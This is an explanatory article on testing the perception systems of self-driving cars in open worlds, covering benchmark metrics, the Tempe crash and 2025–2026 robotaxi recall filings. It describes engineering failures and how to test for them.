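# Perception challenges for agents with imperfect sensing in open worlds

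## What a perception challenge is and how it differs from a standard benchmark

A perception challenge is a test for machines that sense their surroundings imperfectly and act on what they sense, in places where a mistake can kill or injure someone. Self-driving cars are the usual example. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply partial and noisy readings, software turns these into a picture of the road, and the car uses that picture to steer and brake. Engineers mostly test this software on large collections of labelled images, counting how often its output matches the labels. The counts are useful, but engineers can learn little from them about how a car will handle a faded sign, a fallen load or something else its designers didn't anticipate.

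The idea of a different kind of test comes from *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023), a short paper first circulated in 2021–22. It describes how to produce test cases for systems whose perception errors have serious consequences. The paper is far from providing a finished test, and what it leaves out is a good guide to what such a test must contain.

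### An agent that acts on an estimate of the world

In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, Langley (2022) calls anything an agent if it carries out actions that affect its environment over time. The agents discussed here also sense their environment, so each action changes what they sense next. Each cycle has four parts: the true state of the world, the observation the sensors deliver, the belief the agent computes from its observations, and the action it selects given that belief. "Belief" here means a set of probabilities over the possible states.

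Suppose a car is driving at night and there is an object on the road 100 metres ahead. To keep the arithmetic small, let the object be either a cardboard box or a crouching person, with a 10 per cent chance of a person before any reading comes in. At this distance the vision software outputs "box" for 90 per cent of boxes, and also for 40 per cent of people. (All these numbers are invented.) The software outputs "box". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the object is a person is now

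0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05.

The object is actually a person. If the agent keeps only the most likely label, it concludes there is a box on the road. This is a misperception, or perception error, which is a difference between the true state of the world and the state the agent takes it to be in. If the agent keeps the whole belief, it still assigns a 5 per cent chance to a person, which may well be reason enough to slow down. Slowing down gives it time for a second look. Suppose that at 50 metres the software mislabels only 5 per cent of boxes and 5 per cent of people, and now outputs "person". The probability of a person rises from 5 to about 48 per cent.

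The example of the unidentified object at 100 metres comes from *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The study recommends this kind of hedging. The car should slow down and move closer to give the vision system a better chance of recognising the object, and at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks capable of moving, the car should leave it a very wide margin. A test that records only the label at 100 metres doesn't measure any of this behaviour, so it penalises a car that mislabels the object and then recovers, but not one that labels it correctly and drives badly.

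### Closed and open worlds

Classical machine learning assumes a closed world, in which every class of object that a system meets in use has already appeared in its training. Langley identifies two related assumptions behind the usual way of building autonomous systems, that the environment will not change in important ways and that the agent's expertise will stay accurate. Both hold for the game of Go but not for a public road, which is an open world because objects, situations and even rules can turn up that nobody had listed when the agent was built.

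The standard account of what an agent must do in an open world is Langley (2019), *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, which appeared in the proceedings of the main American AI conference in 2020. Langley's example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that works well near the surface of a familiar coast and then enters a new region. Unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers, sonar reflections come back distorted, and the water chemistry near a volcanic vent degrades its batteries. In Langley's statement of the problem, the inputs are an agent, expertise that is good enough for some range of environments, and limited experience of an environment where sudden, unannounced changes have made performance worse. The outputs are when the environment changed and what revised expertise will restore acceptable performance.

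According to Langley, an agent needs four abilities to solve the problem. It must perform its task, monitor for mismatches between what it expects and what it observes, diagnose which part of its expertise is at fault, and repair that part. Langley proposes measuring success with a novelty response curve, which plots performance over time and marks when something new enters the environment. The curve should dip after each mark and climb again as the agent adapts. Because averaging over runs blurs the timing, Langley suggests separately measuring how long the agent takes to detect a change and how fast it improves afterwards. Experimenters have few chances to introduce novelty on purpose in real environments, so he expects most such experiments to run in simulators.

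Amos-Binks and colleagues cite Langley when they call driving an open-world domain, but driving fits his account only loosely. Langley assumes that changes are reasonably stable, so that long-term learning is useful. Many of the dangerous surprises on a road are over in seconds and may never recur in the same form. A car that meets one has no time to diagnose and repair its model of the world, so it has to notice the problem and do something safe. The committee of the National Academies separates this immediate response from long-term learning. The car must detect a novelty and respond appropriately on the spot, while a slower "outer loop" of data collection, retraining and changes to the control software prepares the fleet for the next encounter. The committee adds that novelties will occur even in the conditions for which engineers designed the system, so restricting a car to, say, motorways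 in good weather does not make its environment a closed world.

### How a standard benchmark scores a detector

A standard perception benchmark is a fixed, labelled set of sensor data. For object detection, people have drawn a box around every object of interest in every image and given each box a label from a list, such as car, pedestrian or traffic light. The detector outputs boxes of its own, each with a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. A scoring program then pairs the two sets of boxes. It usually accepts a pair if the labels agree and the boxes overlap enough, where overlap means the area that the boxes share divided by the area that they cover together; 0.5 is a common threshold. A detector box that finds a partner is a true positive (TP), a detector box without a partner is a false positive (FP), and a human-drawn box without a partner is a false negative (FN), in other words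 a missed object. From the three counts come two ratios:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. If the images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector outputs 90 pedestrian boxes, 80 of which each match a different pedestrian, precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and recall is 80/100, or 0.80.

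Both ratios depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. A strict threshold removes doubtful boxes, which tends to raise precision and can only lower recall or leave it alone. To avoid judging a detector at one arbitrary setting, the scoring program sweeps the threshold from strict to lax, traces precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. This is the average precision (AP) for one class. The mean of these values over all C classes on the list is the mean average precision:

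mAP = (AP₁ + AP₂ + … + AP_C) / C

Some benchmarks average again over several overlap thresholds. Either way, the result is a single number that a laboratory can easily reproduce and compare with everyone else's, which has been very useful. The National Academies credit ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images, with spurring the deep-learning methods that transformed computer vision.

Standard detection metrics don't account for how dangerous a missed object is. Recall counts every missed object of a class equally, so in the example above it is 0.80 whether the 20 missed pedestrians were all on a distant pavement or all on the crossing directly in front of the car. Traffic cones also contribute as much to mAP as pedestrians if the benchmark includes both, because mAP gives each class equal weight.

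The list of classes is a second limitation. If "sofa" is not on the list, a sofa lying on a motorway has no label, so a detector loses no points for missing it, gains none for flagging it as an obstacle, and may even be marked down for a false positive. Classes that are on the list have unclear boundaries too. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that a stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and that a driver should sometimes disregard one, for example when it is printed on a shirt, fixed to an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. In those last cases "stop sign" is the correct label, but stopping is the wrong response. Similarly, a detector can get a perfect score for labelling every traffic light carried on a truck, even though those labels may lead the car to brake on a motorway.

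Finally, the images in a standard benchmark are recordings, so an error in one frame does not change the next. Such a test is open-loop, meaning that the agent's output does not affect what comes next. In traffic, a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour that overlooks a cyclist for half a second moves ten metres closer in that time and has fewer ways to avoid a collision. Only a closed-loop test, in which the agent's actions change what it senses next, lets errors build up in this way. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called for environments in which outputs feed back into the surroundings, and for benchmarks with rare events hard enough to challenge people as well.

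The National Academies compare the accuracy of image classifiers with the reliability expected of safety-critical systems. The best classifier in their comparison, taken from a 2019 paper, labels 97.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of one in a billion. Taken at face value, the classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher. The comparison is rough, because the classifier's errors are counted per photograph and the summary of the study gives no unit for the other figure. But the committee's conclusion does not depend on the exact ratio. It concludes that better classifiers alone will not close the gap, and that engineers have to build systems that stay safe even when their components err. They might add radar and lidar for the moments when camera-based recognition fails, or use a component that can measure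 its own uncertainty case by case. Testing the camera software in isolation does not show whether any of these safeguards work.

### The proposal of 2021–22

Amos-Binks and colleagues start from risk management, which they divide into identifying risks and mitigating them. The background is psychological work on anticipatory thinking, which *Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) describes as the deliberate analysis of many relevant futures to spot threats early enough to act on them. Unlike prediction, it need not identify which future will occur. For example, a driver who sees a skateboard roll across the street slows down in case a child is running after it.

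Amos-Binks and colleagues argue that today's AI systems manage risk the way a home insurer does. The insurer works in a nearly closed world, where fire and flood are familiar and ample records of their frequency and cost let it calculate a premium. In their view, AI systems operate in a world where unknown risks far outnumber known ones and keep growing in number. Their examples from this "long tail" include perception systems that caused accidents by mistaking concrete barriers for the horizon. Machine learning is at a disadvantage with such risks because a model learns from what it observes often, and long-tail risks are rare by definition.

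They find the existing remedies too narrow. Researchers have collected natural adversarial examples, which are unmanipulated real-world inputs that people get right and models get wrong, but these collections are laborious to curate and do not change afterwards. Work on adversarial robustness assumes a malicious attacker, but a sign bleached by the weather can also cause errors. Methods that generate adversarial inputs mostly alter single objects and ignore the surrounding scene. *Perception Challenge*, a set of slides by Gilpin, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, adds that driving competitions reward completing a mission or following a trajectory well and have little to do with safety. It also notes that doing better is difficult because data on failures are scarce and it would be unethical to collect more by driving cars into bad situations.

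The proposal therefore centers on a generator, which is software that creates new images or scenes. The slides show all the errors that a system could make as a large region, and the errors that people have observed as a small patch inside it. The generator is supposed to expose more of these errors before any car meets the new cases on a road. The proposal uses a generator at two levels.

The object-bias challenge concerns only the perception system and errors such as mistaking the moon for a yellow traffic light. Amos-Binks and Gilpin give that example in a later paper, *Anticipatory Thinking Assessment*, and also built a small prototype with altered stop signs. Whenever a deployed car mislabels an object, a generative model produces variants of it, such as faded stop signs or odd patterns of shadow. Developers run the perception system on these variants, find out which regularities in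 its training data misled it, and release an improved version. They then repeat the process with the errors that version makes in use.

The rare-scenes challenge assumes that the system labels objects mostly correctly and targets errors about their arrangement. Its generator changes the orientation of ordinary objects, such as by laying a road sign flat on the ground, or combines objects that rarely appear together. Developers write or generate the source material themselves, drawing inspiration from real oddities, so this loop is less closely tied to recorded failures than the one for objects. To keep the results plausible, Amos-Binks and colleagues want to build knowledge of the physical world into the generator.

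The paper also contains two "cognition challenges", which assume good perception and test how an agent balances risks in the game *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*.

Amos-Binks and colleagues classify rare scenes under imperfect perception, yet write that in these cases "the perception is correct". This tension goes away if the state of the world includes more than a list of objects. Whether a traffic light governs the road or is cargo is a fact about the world, so an agent that treats cargo as a signal misperceives, even if it labels every bounding box correctly. On this reading, a challenge must specify in advance which facts belong to the state, and its answer key must include more than a list of boxes.

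### What a working challenge would need

The published proposal does not include a dataset, a score that accounts for consequences, a baseline result from any existing system, or a pass mark. Amos-Binks and colleagues expect that performance on a family of unusual tasks would indicate how competently a system manages risk and give some insight into its future performance. This hypothesis is reasonable, but they report no experiment to support it, and nobody can test it until the missing parts exist.

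Besides pictures, a dataset would need a correct answer for each generated case, but for a sign faded almost to white, that answer is unclear. If people cannot read the sign either, the case cannot reveal a defect peculiar to the machine, so somebody has to test the cases on people and discard the ones they cannot answer. The dataset must also record the true state at every moment alongside the agent's estimate of it. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a crash in the test came from perception or from the planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions based on that estimate.

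The score needs consequence weights, which multiply each error by a number reflecting the harm it would cause. Two of the three researchers, Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, had already seen this need in another setting. In 2019 they observed that recall ignores the cost of preparing for threats, and they devised a measure for plans that combines the share of identified threats a plan covers with the cost of the precautions relative to the damage they guard against. The perception challenge has no such measure. An equivalent for driving would also have to penalize false alarms, since a car that brakes for every shadow will miss few hazards but create new ones. And it would have to reward abstention, where the agent declines to act on a perception that may be wrong and switches to a fallback such as slowing down or calling a person.

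A baseline is the result of an existing system, or of human drivers, on the same cases, and readers can use it to judge whether a score of 70 is good for the state of the art. A pass mark is the score at which a system is good enough to put on a road. Lala (2021) raised the question of a pass mark in *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk at a symposium on anticipatory thinking that November, by asking how good perception must be to equal a human driver's performance. Human parity is a natural candidate, but it is harder to apply than it sounds because people and machines fail on different cases. A car might match the human average and still run into things that no attentive driver would hit.

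A test built from failures in deployment changes with every round, which protects it against developers who tune their systems to the known cases. But it also means that scores from different years refer to different tests. Numbered editions would help, as would a core of unchanged cases that developers never see. A score on one batch of cases also doesn't measure how well a perception system adapts to unknown risks, which Amos-Binks and colleagues say their challenge captures. Measuring adaptation would require something like Langley's response curve alongside the score.

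| | Standard perception benchmark | Perception challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Recorded data that people have selected and labelled | Failures in deployment and rare real scenes, which a generator multiplies |
| Label set | Fixed list of classes | Open: unlisted objects, and familiar objects in unfamiliar roles |
| Weight of errors | Equal for every object of a class | By consequence in principle; the proposal sets no weights |
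| Open or closed loop | Open | Open is enough for single objects; scenes call for a closed loop if the test is to show what an error leads to |
| Change over time | None, apart from occasional new editions | New cases after each round of failures |

### What the National Academies asked of benchmark data

The study by the National Academies, which describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, specifies some of what the proposal lacks. The National Academies find that public datasets exist for very few safety-critical applications, and they set out what each new dataset should contain. Its makers should divide the task into scenarios, quantify how severe the harm could be in each, and supply a range of probability distributions over the scenarios, since nobody knows exactly how often each will occur. The developer must then bring risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, below a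 chosen tolerance under every distribution in the range.

The requirement can be put in symbols. Let scenario k occur with probability p_k, let the system fail in it with probability e_k, and let h_k be the harm of a failure. The system meets the standard if

p₁e₁h₁ + p₂e₂h₂ + … + p_K e_K h_K ≤ τ

for every admissible set of probabilities p, where τ is the tolerance. Take two scenarios with invented values: motorway driving by day, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a harm of 10, and pedestrians at night, with a failure rate of 1 in 100 and a harm of 100. If the night scenario makes up 1 per cent of cases, the risk is about 0.011. If it makes up 10 per cent, the risk is about 0.101, nine times as much. Over the same shift plain accuracy slips from 99.98 to 99.89 per cent, a change that few people would notice on a leaderboard. With a tolerance of 0.05 the system passes under one distribution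 and fails under the other, so it fails the test.

This gives the developer a definite pass mark, but someone still has to choose the tolerance and the range of distributions, and the result depends heavily on both. The committee also concedes that requiring one solution to be robust across the whole range may produce a model so conservative that it performs poorly. It suggests methods that adapt in real time as the mix of scenarios changes, for instance by switching between several models.

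The committee wants benchmark data for whole families of components, including those that detect novelty and those that recognise when a system has left the conditions it was designed for. It also wants tests of the integrated system in its setting, which it calls application-centric evaluation and describes as largely unexplored. Researchers have concentrated on whether a model performs well under expected conditions. They have begun to study slight departures from those conditions, but have barely studied recovery from unexpected ones. The committee concludes that general-purpose metrics are not generally sufficient for evaluating safety, and that each task and operating scenario needs its own. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a research programme of the US National Science Foundation, similarly asks for robustness to unexpected situations and for monitoring, in addition to accuracy.

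Novelty detection is hard to test because once engineers have collected examples of something new, they usually want to train on them, and then the examples are no longer new. This problem applies to perception challenges in general. The National Academies propose varying known properties of objects, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and holding some novel cases back from training to use as a test. Good results on these cases carry over to the road only if the cases resemble the novelties that vehicles later encounter, and their committee says nobody can check this before deployment.

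## How a perception error becomes an accident

Most perception errors on the road cause no harm. A self-driving car may mistake a plastic bag for a stone and brake slightly, or lose track of a cyclist for a tenth of a second. The car processes its sensor readings in stages, and whether an error does harm depends on whether later stages correct it, pass it on or make it worse. Accident reports and recall notices document some of the harmful cases, and we can use them to work out what a perception challenge would need to include to catch such failures in advance.

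### From sensor to brakes

Some designs merge several stages into one neural network, but every car has to do much the same work. Cameras, radar and lidar fail under different conditions, so one sensor can often make up for another. Detection then picks out the readings that belong to an object. If the software misses an object, that object is absent from every later stage unless a later reading or another sensor reveals it.

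Outsiders often cannot tell whether a detection failure caused a collision. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled software after its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The recall report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, and it lists the cause only as "NR". The cars may have missed the barriers, or they may have detected them and driven on.

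Classification gives each detected object a label. A wrong label does little harm if the car treats both kinds of object alike. For example, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist should still brake. The error does more harm when later stages apply different rules to the two labels.

Tracking links the detections of an object over time. It estimates the object's speed and direction, and can keep track of the object when it goes undetected for a few frames. When tracking fails, the car loses an object it has already detected. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported this kind of failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A Zoox vehicle that was stationary, or moving at less than half a metre per second, could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. Zoox considered this highly unlikely at higher speeds, and pointed to a separate system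 that detects impacts and alerts remote staff.

A car can detect, label and track an object correctly and still mispredict where it will go next. CarComplaintData (2025) describes another Zoox recall, for software that mispredicted the movement of vehicles that approached slowly from the side and then stopped. In those situations, the Zoox car might not have been able to avoid a crash.

The planner uses all of this to choose a path and a speed. It can compensate for much of the error by slowing down while perception is uncertain, but it can also make a small error larger by treating a doubtful estimate as certain. The brakes act last, and physics limits how much they can slow the vehicle when a correct perception arrives late.

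### The crash in Tempe

The best-documented case is still the first in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2018, at 9:58 p.m., a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving struck a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

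The woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, from the car's left to its right, at a place without a crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling in the right-hand lane at the speed limit, about 72 kilometres an hour. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
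| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
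| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; warning sounds |

The sensors worked, and the radar detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in the forward camera's recording. The problem began when the software classified her. Uber used the label "other" for unknown objects, and the software never labeled her a pedestrian.

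Because of two design choices, the unstable label led the software to predict the wrong path. The software predicted where an object would go from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its label. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to travel along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Whenever a label changed, the software also discarded the object's previous positions, so it lost the record of the woman's steady movement across the road, which was the only sign of danger. If a label then lasted long enough for a new history to form, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane she was in.

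At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the system again classified her as a stationary unknown object. The planner planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking in. Three tenths of a second later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible.

A correct label would not have fully solved the problem, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their observed speed, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as pedestrians.

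When the software finally registered an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake. Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had added "action suppression", a one-second pause in which the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human in the driver's seat took over. The pause applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. After the pause, the software would brake to its permitted maximum only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and began to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The car did lose some speed in the final seconds, but this was for a planned right turn at the next junction.

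Based on the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of impact when the emergency began, but stopping from 70 kilometres an hour at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres. Braking at once, without the lost second, would have lowered the impact speed only from 63 to around 50 or 55 kilometres an hour, because the system limited how fast braking could build up. Under the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 40. These rough figures suggest that most of the chance to save the woman lay in the 4.4 seconds before the software registered an emergency.

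The last safeguard was the safety driver, whom Uber employed to watch the road and intervene. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and up about 1 second before. The software gave no alert when action suppression began, so the warning came only 0.2 seconds before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

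The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. When police recreated the scene under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a darkly dressed colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

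Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movement with that braking on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic.

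Uber ran its own simulation with its September 2018 software, which keeps an object's history when the label changes and allows for pedestrians who cross anywhere. The software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and the simulated car braked in time. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show which change was responsible.

The fault in Tempe therefore lay first in classification and prediction, and second in the rules for braking. The software's assumptions left out people crossing away from crosswalks, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. A test that exposed the fault would have needed a continuous sequence, starting at least 100 metres away, of a person pushing a bicycle across several lanes at night. Tests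 on single images would have revealed the wrong labels but not the discarded history. Recorded sequences would have been enough to reveal the wrong path, but only a closed-loop test could have revealed the missing second of braking.

### What a recall filing contains

No public investigation of comparable depth exists for the failures of 2026. The main records are recall filings, the companies' own accounts, which a manufacturer must submit to NHTSA when it finds a safety defect. For a robotaxi company that owns its whole fleet, a recall usually means new software or new limits on where the cars may drive. The "Description of the cause" entry is empty in all three of the 2026 filings discussed here, so the reader has to infer the cause from the chronology and the remedy.

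### Zoox and heavy smoke

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas drove into smoke that hid an active fire scene, where firefighters had not yet placed any traffic cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it back out. Zoox recalled all 105 vehicles running the software and released an update on 15 July. The company reported no injuries and said it had experienced no other event of this kind.

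Of the three, this comes closest to a failure of sensing. Smoke hides what lies behind it, and the car also has to recognise the smoke itself as a reason to stay away. Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", which leaves open whether the car failed to register the smoke or registered it and carried on. The hard braking shows only that the car reacted to something once it was inside.

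A useful test would include smoke of varying density that affects every sensor realistically, and an emergency scene without cones or tape. It would reward slowing down before the smoke, but not stopping inside it.

Other self-driving companies have also had trouble at emergency scenes. A week before the Zoox recall became public, the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with what he called a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the complaint covered cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances or failed to recognise smoke and flares.

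### Waymo and freeway construction zones

In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway, had not recognised the construction zone, or both.

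That "and/or" covers two different faults. A car may misunderstand the scene, failing to recognise a closed lane even if it has detected every cone, or it may recognise the closure but make a bad decision to enter the lane to get away from another hazard. Waymo wrote that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests the first fault. The filing leaves the cause unclear for the Bay Area, and the remedy doesn't settle it, because the new software improves recognition, gives construction zones more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one.

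A test would need closures marked only by a sign on a ramp and closures marked by cones with gaps wide enough to drive through, each with and without a competing hazard in the open lanes. It would also have to record whether the car had identified the closure before entering it, so that researchers could distinguish misperception from bad decisions.

Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on another freeway. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then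 suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press).

Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions, and it kept testing on freeways outside California with trained staff behind the wheel. Neither the company nor the department has given a technical cause for the November incidents, so they may come from the old fault or a new one. Before it lifts the ban, the department wants evidence that the cars can both detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

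### Waymo and flooded roads

The flood recall is the closest to a pure decision failure. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a speed limit of 64 kilometres an hour. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), and no one was hurt. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

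On this account, the car had the information it needed but responded too weakly. A perception error is still possible, because "potentially untraversable" could mean anything from a slight suspicion to near certainty, and the filing does not give the car's estimate of the water's depth. If the software estimated that the water was shallow, the error was in perception, and slowing down was a reasonable response to that estimate. If it assigned a serious probability to deep water, the car should have stopped.

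This car would have scored perfectly on a detection benchmark because it detected the water. A test that exposed the fault would have to score whether the car stopped for flooded roads of known depth. The roads would need higher speed limits, since Waymo says the defect is limited to those. Some of the water would have to be shallow enough to drive through safely, or a car could pass by refusing to drive in the rain.

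Waymo's immediate remedy was to use operational controls and altered maps to keep its cars away from places and weather where flooded roads were likely. This did not change how the cars respond to water, and the company was still working on a permanent fix. CBS News reported that in May Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

### Waymo and school buses

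In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo traced this to software released on 20 August 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles that December.

Waymo described how the failure happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move on to clear the way. The car had sensed and labelled the bus correctly, since it reacted to it. The failure came from a wrong estimate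 of another vehicle's intentions, combined with a rule that put clearing the way above staying stopped. Waymo's fix reversed that priority.

A test for this error has to run until the bus retracts its arm. The car stopped correctly before it made the error, so it would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. Developers would also have to repeat the test with every release, even those that don't change the rules for school buses, because the feature had been harmless until an update elsewhere in the software.

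Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025 and believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. By the time of the recall, the district had documented 19 incidents, including one in which a pupil was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

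The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026, and has not yet determined a probable cause. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after the fix was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The public will not know whether the later incidents had the same cause as the earlier ones until one of the agencies publishes its findings.

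### The safety record against human drivers

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars, over the miles driven with no one at the wheel, have had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. NHTSA is investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, close to several double-parked vehicles. A large advantage over human drivers is compatible with the failures in the recall filings, because encounters with school buses and closed lanes make up a small part of all driving and few of the failures there ended in a collision, so those failures hardly affect a crash rate.

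The fleet's mileage also affects how much weight to give a single report. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were driving about two million more each week. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation that October, after one reported incident, it concluded from this mileage that similar incidents had probably happened before.

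## Generating rare and altered objects

A recall filing describes one flooded road or one cloud of smoke. The next flood or smoke cloud will look different, so a developer who tests only the recorded event learns little about how the repaired car will perform in the next one. The object-bias loop that Amos-Binks and colleagues proposed turns each failure into a family of test cases.

### From one mistake to many tests

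Amos-Binks and Gilpin illustrate the loop's input with a TikTok video in which Tesla's driver-assistance software mistakes the moon for a yellow traffic light.

The developer first has to learn of the mistake. A person in the car can see that there is no traffic light, but an empty robotaxi has nobody to notice the error, and its software may assign high confidence to the wrong label. One clue is a map that shows no junction there. Another is the object's apparent size, which grows as the car approaches a real traffic light but stays the same for the moon. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, developed a more general method that trains two models on the same task with different learning methods, then searches real driving data for places where they disagree. This search requires no human labels. It revealed whole categories of failure, most often in situations that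 looked normal, so a developer who collects only odd-looking scenes would miss many failures. However, the method misses any object that both models get wrong in the same way.

The generator then produces variants in which the moon is full or half, white or orange, high or just above the road, behind haze, behind branches or directly above a lamp post. The set also needs real yellow lights of similar size and brightness. Without them, software that ignored every yellow disc would pass the test, even though it would be more dangerous than the software that made the original mistake.

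Next, the developer runs the perception system on all the variants and looks for a pattern in the errors. If the error appears only when there is a post under the moon, the software is probably relying on the post, and if it appears only when the moon is orange, the software is probably relying on colour. The developer can then retrain the model or add a check against the map. The developer should keep some variants out of the retraining because, as Amos-Binks and colleagues note, training on adversarial examples improves results only on the data set in question.

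Once engineers have handled a case, it is no longer new, so the loop uses up its supply of new cases. Others keep appearing, and some are not rare. *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) cites a definition of an edge case as a rare or novel situation that needs specific design attention. That definition covers electric scooters when they first appeared in cities.

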